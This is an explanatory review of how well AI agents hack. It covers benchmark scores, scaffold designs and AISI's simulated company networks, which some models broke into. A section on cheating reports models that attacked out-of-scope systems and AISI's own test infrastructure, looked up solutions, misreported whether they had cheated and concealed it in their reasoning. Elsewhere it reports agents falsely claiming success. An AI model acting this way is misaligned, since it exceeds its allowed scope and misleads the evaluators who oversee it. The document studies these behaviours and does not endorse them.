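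Lovelace and colleagues attribute the three stalled runs to planning and commitment, not to lost memory, because in each run the Kimi system had relevant evidence and failed to turn it into a workable attack. In one, it spent about six rounds on variations of the same failing idea. In another, it found a file whose name was the password it needed, but tried the file's contents instead and then spent about ten rounds guessing logins. The third run did involve forgetting, since the system repeated earlier analysis as if it were new. But it later recovered the clue it needed, and got stuck because it misinterpreted that clue.

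Three runs of an older system are weak evidence, but a newer model behaved similarly on a harder machine. In three exploratory runs, Claude Opus 5 used up its allowance of 60 decisions, almost entirely on surveying and testing. Two of the final records contained no exploit attempts, and the third contained four, none of which produced a foothold. The agent never repeated an identical task, but it kept dividing the same two entry points into smaller questions. The scaffold may be partly responsible, since it let the planner add only one task at a time and limited how much work could go into each decision.

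The two explanations overlap. If an agent writes down a password and never uses it, a reviewer could reasonably call that a memory failure or a planning failure. The balance has probably also shifted from memory towards planning. Lost context was the most frequent cause of failure in the original PentestGPT evaluation, when models could take in much less text. In the runs with Claude Opus 5, the problem looked more like planning. But memory still matters in long attacks. When Deng and colleagues added external memory to PentestGPT v2, running GPT-5.2, it captured four machines on a simulated network instead of three. They attribute the gain to the agent retaining passwords it had found earlier.

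### Does the model matter more than the scaffold?

If a coding agent with a short prompt can beat most specialised systems, the scaffold may hardly matter any more. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) seems to support this. The team built a single agent, a version with an evaluator that could reject proposed steps, and a version that also had a planner. They first solved 30 public web challenges by hand, so that they could see where the agents went wrong, and then tested all three versions on them. The official solutions to these challenges are unpublished.

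The single agent solved 9 of the 30 with GPT-4.1 and 19 with GPT-5. Both of the more elaborate versions also solved 19 with GPT-5, and Claude Code solved 19 with Claude Opus 4.5.

However, the GPT-5 systems had three tries at each challenge and Claude Code had only one. The GPT-5 systems solved an average of 15.0, 16.7 and 17.7 challenges per run, so Claude Code was slightly ahead, although it used a different model. Adding a planner and evaluator mostly made the results more consistent. The single agent solved 12 challenges on all three tries, while the version with a planner and evaluator solved 16. That version also cost about a third less per challenge, but took almost three times as long.

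A fair comparison changes either the model or the scaffold and leaves the other alone. Several results come close to that:

| What changed | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model, from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 | Single-agent design | 9 to 19 of 30 challenges (Bouchari and colleagues) |
| Model, from GPT-4o to GPT-5 | Five older scaffolds | 27–39% to 40–49% of 104 challenges (Deng and colleagues) |
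| Scaffold, from plain command access to PentestGPT v2 | GPT-5.2 | 54% to 85% of 104 challenges (Deng and colleagues) |
| Scaffold, from the worst to the best of 13 | DeepSeek V3.2 | 18 to 88 of 130 points (Peng and colleagues) |

Deng and colleagues argue that differences between the older scaffolds fade as models improve, and that the gap more than halved between GPT-4o and GPT-5. The relative gap did, but the absolute gap only shrank from 12 to 9 percentage points. With GPT-5.2, four of those scaffolds still ranged from 50% to 61%. The same model with plain command access reached 54%, so most of the older scaffolds were adding little or nothing on a modern model.

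Peng and colleagues' results fit this. Two of their purpose-built systems were based on the coding agents, so comparing each with its base agent gives a rough estimate of how much the added security features helped. The system based on Kimi CLI scored 77, against 72 for Kimi CLI alone, and the one based on Claude Code scored 68, against 69 for Claude Code alone. With two runs per challenge, neither difference means much.

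But a good scaffold can still add a lot. In PentestGPT v2, better tool handling took the success rate from 54% to 68%, difficulty-based planning took it to 77% and external memory to 85%. On a simulated network of five machines, better tools alone made no difference, while planning and memory each added one captured machine. (The researchers added the parts in a fixed order, so another order might divide the credit differently.)

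The same study casts doubt on Bouchari and colleagues' suggestion that a score of 19 out of 30 challenges reflects a limit on how models reason about security. Those 30 challenges come from the collection of 104 on which Deng and colleagues tested PentestGPT v2. In its best result, using Claude Opus 4.5, PentestGPT v2 failed only nine of the 104. Even if all nine were among the 30, it would have solved 21, more than Claude Code did with the same model.

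Most of the evidence for scaffolds comes from people who built one. Deng and colleagues ran the competing systems with default settings and reported an advantage of about 30 percentage points for their own. In Peng and colleagues' comparison, the best system beat the better coding agent by only 12 points. A survey by He and colleagues, with Deng as a co-author, also concludes that progress came from specific design improvements and not just from larger models. But it mostly compares scores from different benchmarks and models, so it can't separate the effects of design and model size. Its best example is Incalmo, which lets the model choose broad actions and leaves the detailed commands to other software. Incalmo succeeded in 37 of 40 simulated networks, compared with three for the strongest single agent.

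The model seems to matter more than a typical scaffold, but not more than the best ones. A better model improved nearly every system researchers tried it in. A more complicated scaffold often didn't help, and a badly designed one kept the model from using much of its ability.

### Which failures remain

Much of what early scaffolds did was compensate for weak models. They shortened tool output to fit small context windows, split up instructions that the model couldn't follow, and looked up tools it didn't know. Deng and colleagues find that newer models need much less of this help. Opus 4.8's complete runs on the practice machines also suggest that a strong model in a good scaffold can now complete attacks of around 14 steps, at least where the weaknesses are well known.

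Some of the remaining failures have little to do with intelligence. Bouchari and colleagues' agents recognised every challenge that involved planting a script in a web page, but completed none because they had no browser to run the script in. They also failed a challenge that required simultaneous actions, because the purpose-built systems could do only one thing at a time and Claude Code didn't identify the requirement. Developers can add the missing capabilities. AWE, which has a browser for checking its results, solved 87% of the script-planting challenges in the same collection, according to He and colleagues.

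Recognising an unusual weakness is harder. The planner in Bouchari and colleagues' system identified the weakness in 23 of the 30 challenges, and the agents exploited 19 of those. They did worst on flaws in a site's business logic, such as a shop that lets customers skip the payment step. Nothing is technically broken, so the agents have to work out what the site is supposed to do. They tended to look for standard technical flaws instead.

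A weaker model can get stuck at the exploit. Peng and colleagues found that in about 57% of runs on a challenge built around a published vulnerability, the model identified the vulnerability but couldn't produce a working exploit. On another challenge, which required exploiting several weaknesses in sequence, the model completed the attack in only about 17% of runs.

Agents also still falsely claim success when they run on better models. Eight of the 13 purpose-built systems reported a wrong value for the hidden string at least once, and the problem persisted when the researchers switched to Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2. An agent that makes this mistake may stop before it has broken in. The newer PentestGPT guards against this by accepting a finding only if the quoted evidence appears word for word in a tool's output.

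Unfamiliar targets were still a problem for the models of 2025. PentestGPT v2 failed on a practice machine that used an undocumented communication protocol. It stopped after three attempts because its difficulty estimate couldn't distinguish a hopeless lead from one that needed a new idea. It did better on 13 machines that were released during a live competition in 2025 and had no public solutions. It solved ten, including all the easy and medium ones, but neither of the two in the hardest category.

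In February 2026, Deng and colleagues predicted that agents would have lasting trouble with decoys, which can feed them false evidence, and with tests that last for weeks. They did not base either prediction on an experiment.

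## How well do models solve single hacking tasks, and what do the scores mean?

Most published scores for AI hacking come from benchmarks, which are sets of separate tasks such as exploiting one program or getting into one server. These scores can be hard to interpret. In *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 announcement of that model, OpenAI reported that the model scored 100% on a benchmark of browser exploits but 39% on a version rebuilt from newer vulnerabilities.

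### What the tests require

Many benchmarks consist of capture-the-flag tasks. To get the hidden string, or flag, an agent may have to break a weak cipher or work out what a small program does. InterCode-CTF, the first interactive set for language models, took 100 tasks from a contest for school students. GPT-4 solved 40 of them, as Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) recount in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*

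Later task sets are harder. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes NYU CTF Bench as a large collection across several categories and difficulty levels. Cybench uses professional-level tasks and divides them into subtasks, which show how far an agent got. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has its own tasks, including an expert-level set.

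Other benchmarks use published vulnerabilities in real software. CVE-Bench covers flaws in web applications. CyberGym gives the agent a description of an old flaw and requires an input that triggers it, though taking control of a computer would require further steps. ExploitGym requires a working exploit and varies the target's protections to measure the effect of each.

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, also tests exploits, using 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, each flaw has 16 automatic checks in five tiers. An agent gets some credit for reaching the faulty code and full credit for running any code it chooses.

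None of these tests requires a model to find a vulnerability that nobody knew about. *FrontierCyber*, from the AI testing company Irregular, describes a benchmark that partly does. Irregular gives an agent a real phone, database or other system and a fixed goal, such as reading somebody's messages. It plants no flaw and doesn't tell the agent where to look. Reaching the goal reveals a hidden value, so the company can verify success without knowing the route in advance. Some challenges use old software with known flaws, so a solved challenge isn't always a new discovery.

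A model's score depends as much on the amount of help it gets as on the type of task. In an early experiment cited by *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of known vulnerabilities when given their published descriptions, and 7% without them.

### One attempt or many?

The simplest score is the success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. Many benchmarks instead report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then

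pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 30% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. So a tester could truthfully report either 30% or 97% for the same model on the same task.

Which figure is more useful depends on what happens when an attempt fails. An attacker who can practise on a private copy of a program needs only one working exploit, so pass@k is more useful. On a company's live network, a failed attempt may alert the defenders, so the success rate on the first attempt matters more.

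The formula works for a single task but gives misleading results for an average over many tasks. If a model always solves half of the tasks and never solves the other half, it scores 50% with one attempt and 50% with a thousand. Real results fall between this extreme and the formula's prediction. SRE-Bench tests whether models can work out how a program functions without seeing its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, solved 55.9% of its tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four, according to OpenAI. Applying the formula to the 55.9% would have given about 96% within four attempts, but Sol kept failing most of the tasks it had failed once. Astra solved 88.0% in one attempt and 99.2% within four.

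Repeated attempts also affect scores in one of the largest public tests of break-ins. In *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*, Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the addresses of 300 servers and no other information about them. Each server ran one vulnerable service and either one or three secure ones. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, breaking into 69.3% of the servers with one secure service and 68.7% of those with three. The weakest model, from 2024, broke into 12.0% and 10.7%.

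The researchers counted a server as solved if a model got in on any of three tries. Gemini's success rate per try on the easier servers could therefore be anywhere from 23%, if it got into each solved server only once, to 69%, if it got in every time. The 300 servers also contained only 30 different vulnerabilities, each placed in ten different surroundings, so they provide less independent evidence than 300 unrelated servers would.

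An agent succeeded in this test if it could run commands on the server. The agents had a toolkit of ready-made exploits, so a large part of the task was recognising the vulnerable service and choosing the right exploit. Gemini could exploit a flaw that became public after its training data ended because the toolkit contained an exploit for it. This is a realistic way to break in, since criminals can get the same toolkit, but it is little evidence of whether a model can write an exploit from scratch. All 19 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are well out of date.

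Among models with scores on LiveBench, a general benchmark, those that scored higher tended to get into more servers. The correlation was 0.89 on the easier servers and 0.83 on the harder ones. So developers may raise a model's hacking ability without trying to.

### Scores in late 2026

Some older benchmarks have become too easy to distinguish the best models. Kouremetis (2026) notes in *Every Model Cheats* that Anthropic called Cybench "saturated" after Claude Opus 4.6 passed nearly all of it. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* that by July 2026 models were outgrowing hacking benchmarks in general.

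In June, Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reported CyberGym scores that were all above 80%. The leading models' scores on AISI's expert tasks were also close, according to gentic.news, though the models still failed more than a quarter of the tasks.

Scores are much lower on BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?*, a ranking updated on 25 November. It tests agents on 100 practice websites and APIs that are kept private. An agent gets no source code or hints, and must prove four successive stages of an attack before a target counts as solved. The maker also sells practice targets for training AI, so it benefits if models seem to need more practice.

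| Benchmark | Leading score | For comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI expert tasks | GPT-5.5, 71.4% | Claude Mythos Preview, 68.6% | gentic.news |
| CyberGym | GPT-5.5-Cyber, 85.6% | Claude Mythos 5, 83.8% | Neowin |
| ExploitGym | GPT-6 Astra, 42.4% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 30.3% | OpenAI |
| ExploitBench | GPT-6 Astra, 100% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 78.5% | OpenAI |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 flaws | GPT-6 Astra, 39.0% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.5% | OpenAI |
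| BB Arena | Claude Opus 5, 22 of 100 | Grok 4.6, 21 of 100 | BB Arena |

Even scores on the same benchmark can be hard to compare. Neowin reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% on ExploitGym, well above the score of the later GPT-5.6 Sol. But GPT-5.5-Cyber is a specialised security model, and OpenAI removed the six-hour time limit when it tested Sol and Astra, though it says this made little difference. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) tested the newer GPT-6.2 Astra on a whole simulated network, not on single tasks.

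The best evidence on new vulnerabilities is Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Astra solved 86 of FrontierCyber's 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol. Irregular ran both models on the same snapshot of the benchmark, which matters because a challenge gets easier once somebody publishes the flaw. Astra's successes included finding a new flaw in a widely used database system that let it run commands with the database server's privileges. It also found a way for a phone app with permission only to read text messages to change or delete them.

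Irregular sorts the challenges by predicted difficulty into easy, medium, hard and elite. Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%, respectively. Neither model solved any elite challenges. Irregular has to estimate difficulty before anyone knows a solution, and the results suggest that its estimates are rough, since both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. The overall improvement from Sol to Astra is convincing, but the bands don't show exactly how difficult an attack Astra can manage.

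Irregular concludes that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that it did so in expert-led assessments. Astra escaped a hardened browser's sandbox, which normally confines a web page's code, and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws to gain full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary account. The two assessments used different targets and methods, so both findings can be true. A benchmark with fixed settings may miss what experts can get the same model to do, but its results are easier to compare.

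Irregular also ran two other sets of tests. One of them, CyScenarioBench, consists of multi-stage attacks. The average success rate on it rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for Astra. Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once, so the choice of measure again matters. An earlier model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had completed none, according to Irregular's *Model Evaluation*.

The other set, Atomic Challenges, covers narrower skills. Astra's success rate was 100% on network attacks and on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, where Sol had already reached 94% and 85%. But on evading detection, Astra's rate was 52% and Sol's was 51%. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, was also strongest on these narrow tasks and solved three of them.

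### What inflates a score

A model's training text may already contain the answer to a task, because it can include write-ups of old hacking contests and discussions of published flaws. A model with web search can also look up a solution during the test.

*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* cites evidence of both problems from the CTFusion project. Agents scored 14.4% on NYU CTF Bench, whose tasks are old, and 6.3% on live contests, though the live tasks may simply be harder. Giving one agent web search raised its score from about 13% to 24%, and several of the flags it submitted came from public solutions.

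OpenAI rebuilt ExploitBench because of this concern, using 20 serious V8 flaws from June to August 2026. Astra scored 100% on the old version and 39% on the new one, but the drop doesn't measure how much it had memorised, because the versions also differ in other ways. OpenAI says some of the new flaws may not allow an attacker to run code under the test's conditions, so a perfect score may be impossible. Recent flaws in a heavily defended browser may also be harder to exploit. Separating these causes would require running both versions on a model trained before any of the flaws became public.

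The two versions are also scored differently. The standard version gives partial credit, while the new one counts only exploits that run code of the attacker's choice. This can't explain Astra's drop, because Astra had a perfect score on the standard version and so had already passed every check. It probably explains part of Sol's much steeper drop, from 78.5% to 5.5%.

Partial credit can make a model look more dangerous than it is. In May 2026, The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reported that GPT-5.5 passed an average of 5.51 of ExploitBench's 16 checks, or 34%, but reached the top tier, a complete exploit, on only two of the 41 flaws, or 5%. Averages can also understate the gap between models. Claude Mythos Preview passed 9.90 checks on average, less than twice as many as GPT-5.5, but produced complete exploits for 21 flaws, about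 ten times as many.

(These runs included what The Decoder calls occasional human hints. According to Anthropic, the test software inserted them automatically, and they only told a model to wrap up or to use more of its remaining turns.)

#### Cheating

An agent can also get the flag by breaking the rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations. AISI defines cheating as taking a forbidden or out-of-scope action to reach the goal by an unintended shortcut, and doesn't assume the model means to deceive anyone. Models searched the internet for solutions, probed the test software for answers and attacked computers that weren't the target.

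All five models in the analysis of AISI's cyber tests tried to cheat without being prompted to. The share of runs in which a model tried ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less. In one case, a set-up error had made the task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own test systems. This triggered a security alert but did no damage.

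AISI found these attempts by having another language model read the record of each run. That model may have missed some, so the true rates could be higher. The rates count attempts, whether or not they succeeded. AISI's staff also read the records behind its published scores, and as far as AISI knows, undetected cheating hasn't inflated any of those scores. The finding is more worrying for benchmarks whose owners check only whether the submitted flag is correct.

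Asking a model whether it cheated isn't a reliable check. AISI found that models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Reading a model's written reasoning wasn't enough either, because in 40% of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating cases the reasoning gave no sign of it.

Kouremetis, of the security company Dreadnode, found that cheating had a much larger effect on scores. He gave 22 models 23 tasks under three sets of instructions and audited each of the 1,518 runs. Under the ordinary instructions, models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. Cheating inflated some models' scores by as much as five times.

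Earlier audits had found far less cheating. NIST found it in 0.3% of logs from Cybench, and another study found it in 3.4% of successful runs. These numbers should not be treated as a trend, because AISI's figures count attempts in all runs, while the 37.1% is a share of passes. The amount of cheating found probably depends heavily on whether agents have internet access and how thoroughly auditors look for it.

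With the sternest warning against cheating, the rate of cheating in Kouremetis's study fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four sometimes cheated more after being told not to. Training may work better than warnings. OpenAI built a test in which models faced very hard or impossible tasks and could attack off-limits systems instead. OpenAI reported that Sol did so in 56% of tests and Astra never did, though the launch announcement two days later gives 48% for Sol. The test is OpenAI's own and covers only one kind of cheating.

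#### How agents actually got the flag

Milner and colleagues examined the same problem by reconstructing how agents obtained each flag. They ran six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 240 challenges from four benchmarks, for 1,435 attempts in total. They used two language models to label every step and check whether the agent had actually attacked the target before the flag first appeared. People then resolved the cases where the flag first appeared in the agent's own reasoning.

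The agents recovered 1,056 flags. For 72.9% of these, the record showed a successful attack. For another 10.9%, the agent had found the answer by reasoning, and a person confirmed this. It seems fair to count those as solved, since a cipher puzzle may require only reasoning. The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support.

In 151 of the cases with unsupported flags, the flag was exposed somewhere the agent could read it. Only 17 involved recalling the answer or looking it up online. Most of the inflation in this study therefore came from badly built challenges. Writing new tasks won't necessarily fix this, because a new task can also leave its flag in a readable file.

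The study also describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the target website. It found the contest organisers' public solution online and copied the flag from it. The benchmark would have recorded this as a successful web attack.

Counting only flags with a visible attack lowered every model's score by 17% to 23%. It also changed the models' ranking, with a correlation of only 0.60 between the old order and the new one. The share of flags with no visible attack varied more by benchmark than by model. It was 31.0% of recovered flags on Cybench and 8.6% on CTFTiny, another of the four benchmarks.

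The labels aren't perfect. Security researchers who checked a sample of 92 cases without seeing the labels agreed with 93.5% of the genuine solves and 86.7% of the cases without a demonstrated attack. Some tasks are so simple that even a person can't tell whether reading the flag was the intended attack or a shortcut.

### What hides ability

Tight limits can make a capable model look weak. Milner and colleagues stopped each attempt at $3, and the typical model recovered only 36% of Cybench's flags, yet Anthropic had reported nearly 100% on it for an older model. The two tests also used different scaffolds, and the trace study includes targets that agents couldn't reach, so the $3 cap isn't the only explanation.

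The effect is clearer for GPT-5.6 Sol on the rebuilt ExploitBench. It scored 5.5% in runs limited to 300 turns, but OpenAI reports that it scored 11.5% at similar settings with fewer limits. Astra's score was about seven times the first figure but only about three times the second.

Poor tools have a similar effect. Luo and colleagues attribute most failures by the strongest models to inadequate tools and mistakes in using them, rather than to weak reasoning. They deliberately used a simple scaffold to compare the models themselves, but an attacker has no reason to limit a model this way.

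When a task has several steps, an early mistake can hide skill at a later one. *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (2026) tested five open-source systems on 70 web targets. To measure exploitation separately, the researchers gave the agents correct information about the target instead of relying on what the agents had found. They concluded that ordinary tests underestimate how well agents can exploit a weakness, because many agents fail before they reach it. An unattended agent would still fail in those cases, but a person who can supply the missing information may get much more out of the same model.

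Scoring only complete solutions can also hide progress. Al-Kaswan and colleagues tested ten relatively cheap models on ten practice machines and gave credit for intermediate steps, such as recovering a password. The best model completed 35% of the steps on average. In preliminary tests no agent had fully taken over any machine, so without partial credit they would all have scored zero. The researchers excluded expensive models, so the results don't show what the best models of 2026 could do.

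Refusals also lower scores. The public version of Astra refuses to write exploits, so a tester using it would see much less capability than OpenAI did when it tested the model without its normal safeguards. The lower score is the right one for judging what an ordinary customer can get, but a poor guide to what somebody with the unrestricted model could do.

Agents may also find solutions that the test's designers didn't expect. Tsarimi (2026), in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is Now Our Best Hacking Model*, describes a test by the security company Enclave in which that model successfully attacked all 11 vulnerable targets and none of the four whose vulnerabilities Enclave had fixed. According to a review of the logs, it followed the planned route on six of the 11 and an unexpected one on the other five. An unexpected route isn't necessarily cheating, because a real attacker doesn't have to follow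 the designer's route.

Similarly, on the rebuilt ExploitBench, where the task was to exploit specified flaws, Astra found and used two zero-days that weren't on the list. A strict marker might reject these exploits, but finding a new flaw in a major browser is more impressive than exploiting a known one.

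## Can an AI agent break through a whole simulated company network?

A model that can break into one server may still be unable to get from there to a company's most valuable data. Testers measure this ability on cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent has to plan an attack, carry out many steps that depend on one another and recover when something fails. Until April 2026, no model had completed either of the two ranges that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) then used. By December, two models had broken through a harder range in every run they completed.

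### Why a long attack is harder than its steps

Take an attack with 32 steps, all of which have to succeed. If the agent gets one try at each, the tries are independent and each succeeds 95% of the time, the probability of completing the attack is

0.95³² ≈ 0.19

So an agent that rarely fails at any single step would fail at the whole attack about four times in five. With a 99% chance of success at each step, it would complete the attack 72% of the time. A small improvement at each step can therefore sharply raise a model's results on a range.

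This calculation assumes that one failed step ends the attack, which is often untrue. An agent whose stolen password doesn't work can look for another. Suppose an agent succeeds at each step only 80% of the time. With one try per step, it would complete fewer than one attack in 1,000 (0.8³² ≈ 0.0008). With three independent tries per step, it would get through each step 99.2% of the time (1 − 0.2³) and complete 77% of its attacks, far more than the more accurate agent that gets only one try.

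Retrying helps less than this if the agent keeps making the same mistake. An agent that overlooks a weakness once may well overlook it again, and Lovelace and colleagues watched one spend several rounds on variations of a single failing idea. Steps also differ in difficulty. If an agent can't do one of the 32 and has no way around it, it will fail even if it can do the other 31. A network with several possible routes is easier to break through, because the agent can abandon a step it can't do and try another route.

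### The Last Ones

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The network has around 20 machines in four sections, according to The Decoder, and the agent starts without login credentials. Its goal is to copy sensitive data out of a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reuses AISI's data to study how computing budgets affect scores. It groups the steps into nine milestones so that an incomplete attack still earns some credit.

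AISI ran eight earlier models on the range, from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6, and none completed it. Opus 4.6 did best, averaging 16 steps over ten attempts. The two oldest models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, were at a disadvantage because AISI limited them to 10 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) per attempt, while it allowed every later model up to 100 million in some attempts.

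In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and got through 22 steps on average.

These two figures give a rough idea of where it failed. The three complete attacks account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps completed across all ten attempts, so the seven incomplete ones must have averaged about 18 steps each. If every step had been equally hard and a single failure had ended the attempt, a model that finished 30% of the time would have averaged only about 12 steps in its failed attempts. Mythos Preview got further, which suggests that it handled most steps reliably and that a few hard ones later in the attack stopped it, though ten attempts are too few to be sure.

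AISI later received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in the model's development. It completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. AISI takes this as a sign that a model can become noticeably more capable without a new release. The improvement on this range is weak evidence by itself, because if the two versions were equally capable, the newer one would still do at least this much better almost one time in five. The newer checkpoint also completed AISI's other range, which the older one had failed to complete, and this makes a real improvement more likely.

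OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete The Last Ones. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts. AISI later reported 3 of 10, a difference too small to mean much.

All these success rates depend on the token budget. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expects it would have got further with a larger budget.

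By the summer, newer models had overtaken both. In a comparison reported by The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved the best result on The Last Ones, ahead of Claude Mythos 5. The best of the open-weight models in the comparison performed about as well as the older Claude Opus 4.5.

But The Last Ones is an easy target in some ways. AISI planted a weak route for the agent to find, gave it access to the network from the start, and left out the defensive software that many companies use. Nobody was watching the network, so an agent could set off alarms without consequence. AISI concluded from Mythos Preview's results only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access. AISI couldn't say how the model would do against a well-defended network.

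### Cooling Tower

AISI's other early range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system. Such systems run physical machinery, so an intruder who reaches one may be able to stop a production line or damage equipment. They often use specialised devices and protocols, and a model's training data may include much less text about these than about office computers.

The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested did not complete Cooling Tower. This was poor evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment, because the model got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections. AISI reports that the newer checkpoint completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so.

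*AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes more recent trials on real equipment, which the American contractor Booz Allen ran in an isolated industrial laboratory. The AI models met every objective in eight scenarios, found their way around unfamiliar industrial systems and moved physical equipment within minutes. In one case, they went from a compromised point at the edge of the network to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes.

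Booz Allen's trials were more realistic than a simulation because machinery actually moved. But the company sells cybersecurity services and designed the scenarios itself, and a perfect score may mean they were fairly easy. Sixteen minutes is far less than the 20 hours that AISI allows an expert for The Last Ones, so the route was probably much shorter. Still, both tests suggest that unfamiliar industrial equipment is not much of an obstacle to a capable agent that can reach it.

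### Zero Energy

After Mythos Preview's success, AISI expected that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish the best models, so it built a series of harder ones. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

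#### How AISI hardened the network

AISI built the range with SpecterOps, an American security company. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cybersecurity agency, helped review the design. The builders also used threat modelling, in which designers work out how someone might attack a system and add defences accordingly.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several of the protections. The company's office, administrative and research systems are separate, so an attacker who controls one does not automatically control the others. Administrators do sensitive work on a dedicated computer, which makes their credentials harder to steal from an ordinary laptop. Machines sign or encrypt the messages they exchange, so the messages are harder to forge or read. Security software on the machines automatically looks for suspicious activity. A furniture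 wholesaler with eighty employees would probably have only some of these protections.

AISI also planted no route into the network. In a range with a planted route, the builders know a solution exists, and an agent that works through the usual weaknesses has a good chance of finding it. On Zero Energy, the agent had to find a mistake or weakness that the builders and reviewers had missed. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the range as a test of whether models can discover and exploit such a path on their own.

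AISI told the agents only their objective, which was to take administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network. The agents had access to the network but no login credentials or internet access.

#### What happened

AISI tested three OpenAI models, and the two newest solved the range in every completed run:

| Model | Completed runs that solved the range | Median time | Median cost |
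|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Many headlines used this time, although a typical run took almost three times as long. Some coverage also contrasted the five hours with the five months AISI had spent building the range. As Thesis9 points out, this compares passing a test with building one. It doesn't show how long a human intruder would have needed.

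A model that succeeds in all 12 runs could still fail on later ones. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 about one time in twenty. But even 78% on this network would be much higher than the 30% that Mythos Preview first achieved on a weakly defended one.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used only 73.1 million tokens, fewer than the 100 million that AISI had allowed for The Last Ones. Constantin reports that the tests ran from 10 to 13 November. Twelve runs of these lengths don't fit into four days one after another, so AISI must have run several at once. An attacker could also target several companies at once this way.

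GPT-5.6 Sol failed on Zero Energy despite its leading result on The Last Ones, so a high score on a weakly defended network is a poor guide to success on a hardened one. Modest improvements at each step of a long attack can be enough to produce the jump from no successes to 23 out of 23, so the Astra models weren't necessarily much better at each step. AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

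#### Original research by the models

How the Astra models worked may matter more than how often they succeeded. Most agents in earlier tests succeeded by recognising a known weakness and applying a known method. In Luo and colleagues' test of 300 servers, for example, the agents had a toolkit of ready-made exploits. On Zero Energy, the Astra models did what AISI calls "original and experimental security research". They formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. Zorz adds that the work drew on knowledge of cryptography and the inner workings of operating systems and network protocols.

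AISI had not seen this behaviour in its ranges before, perhaps partly because the earlier ranges had weak routes left for agents to find, so agents had little need for original research. Even so, the Astra models could do such research when they needed to, and they succeeded each time. This is a clear advance on the early 2026 agents that collected evidence but couldn't turn it into a workable attack.

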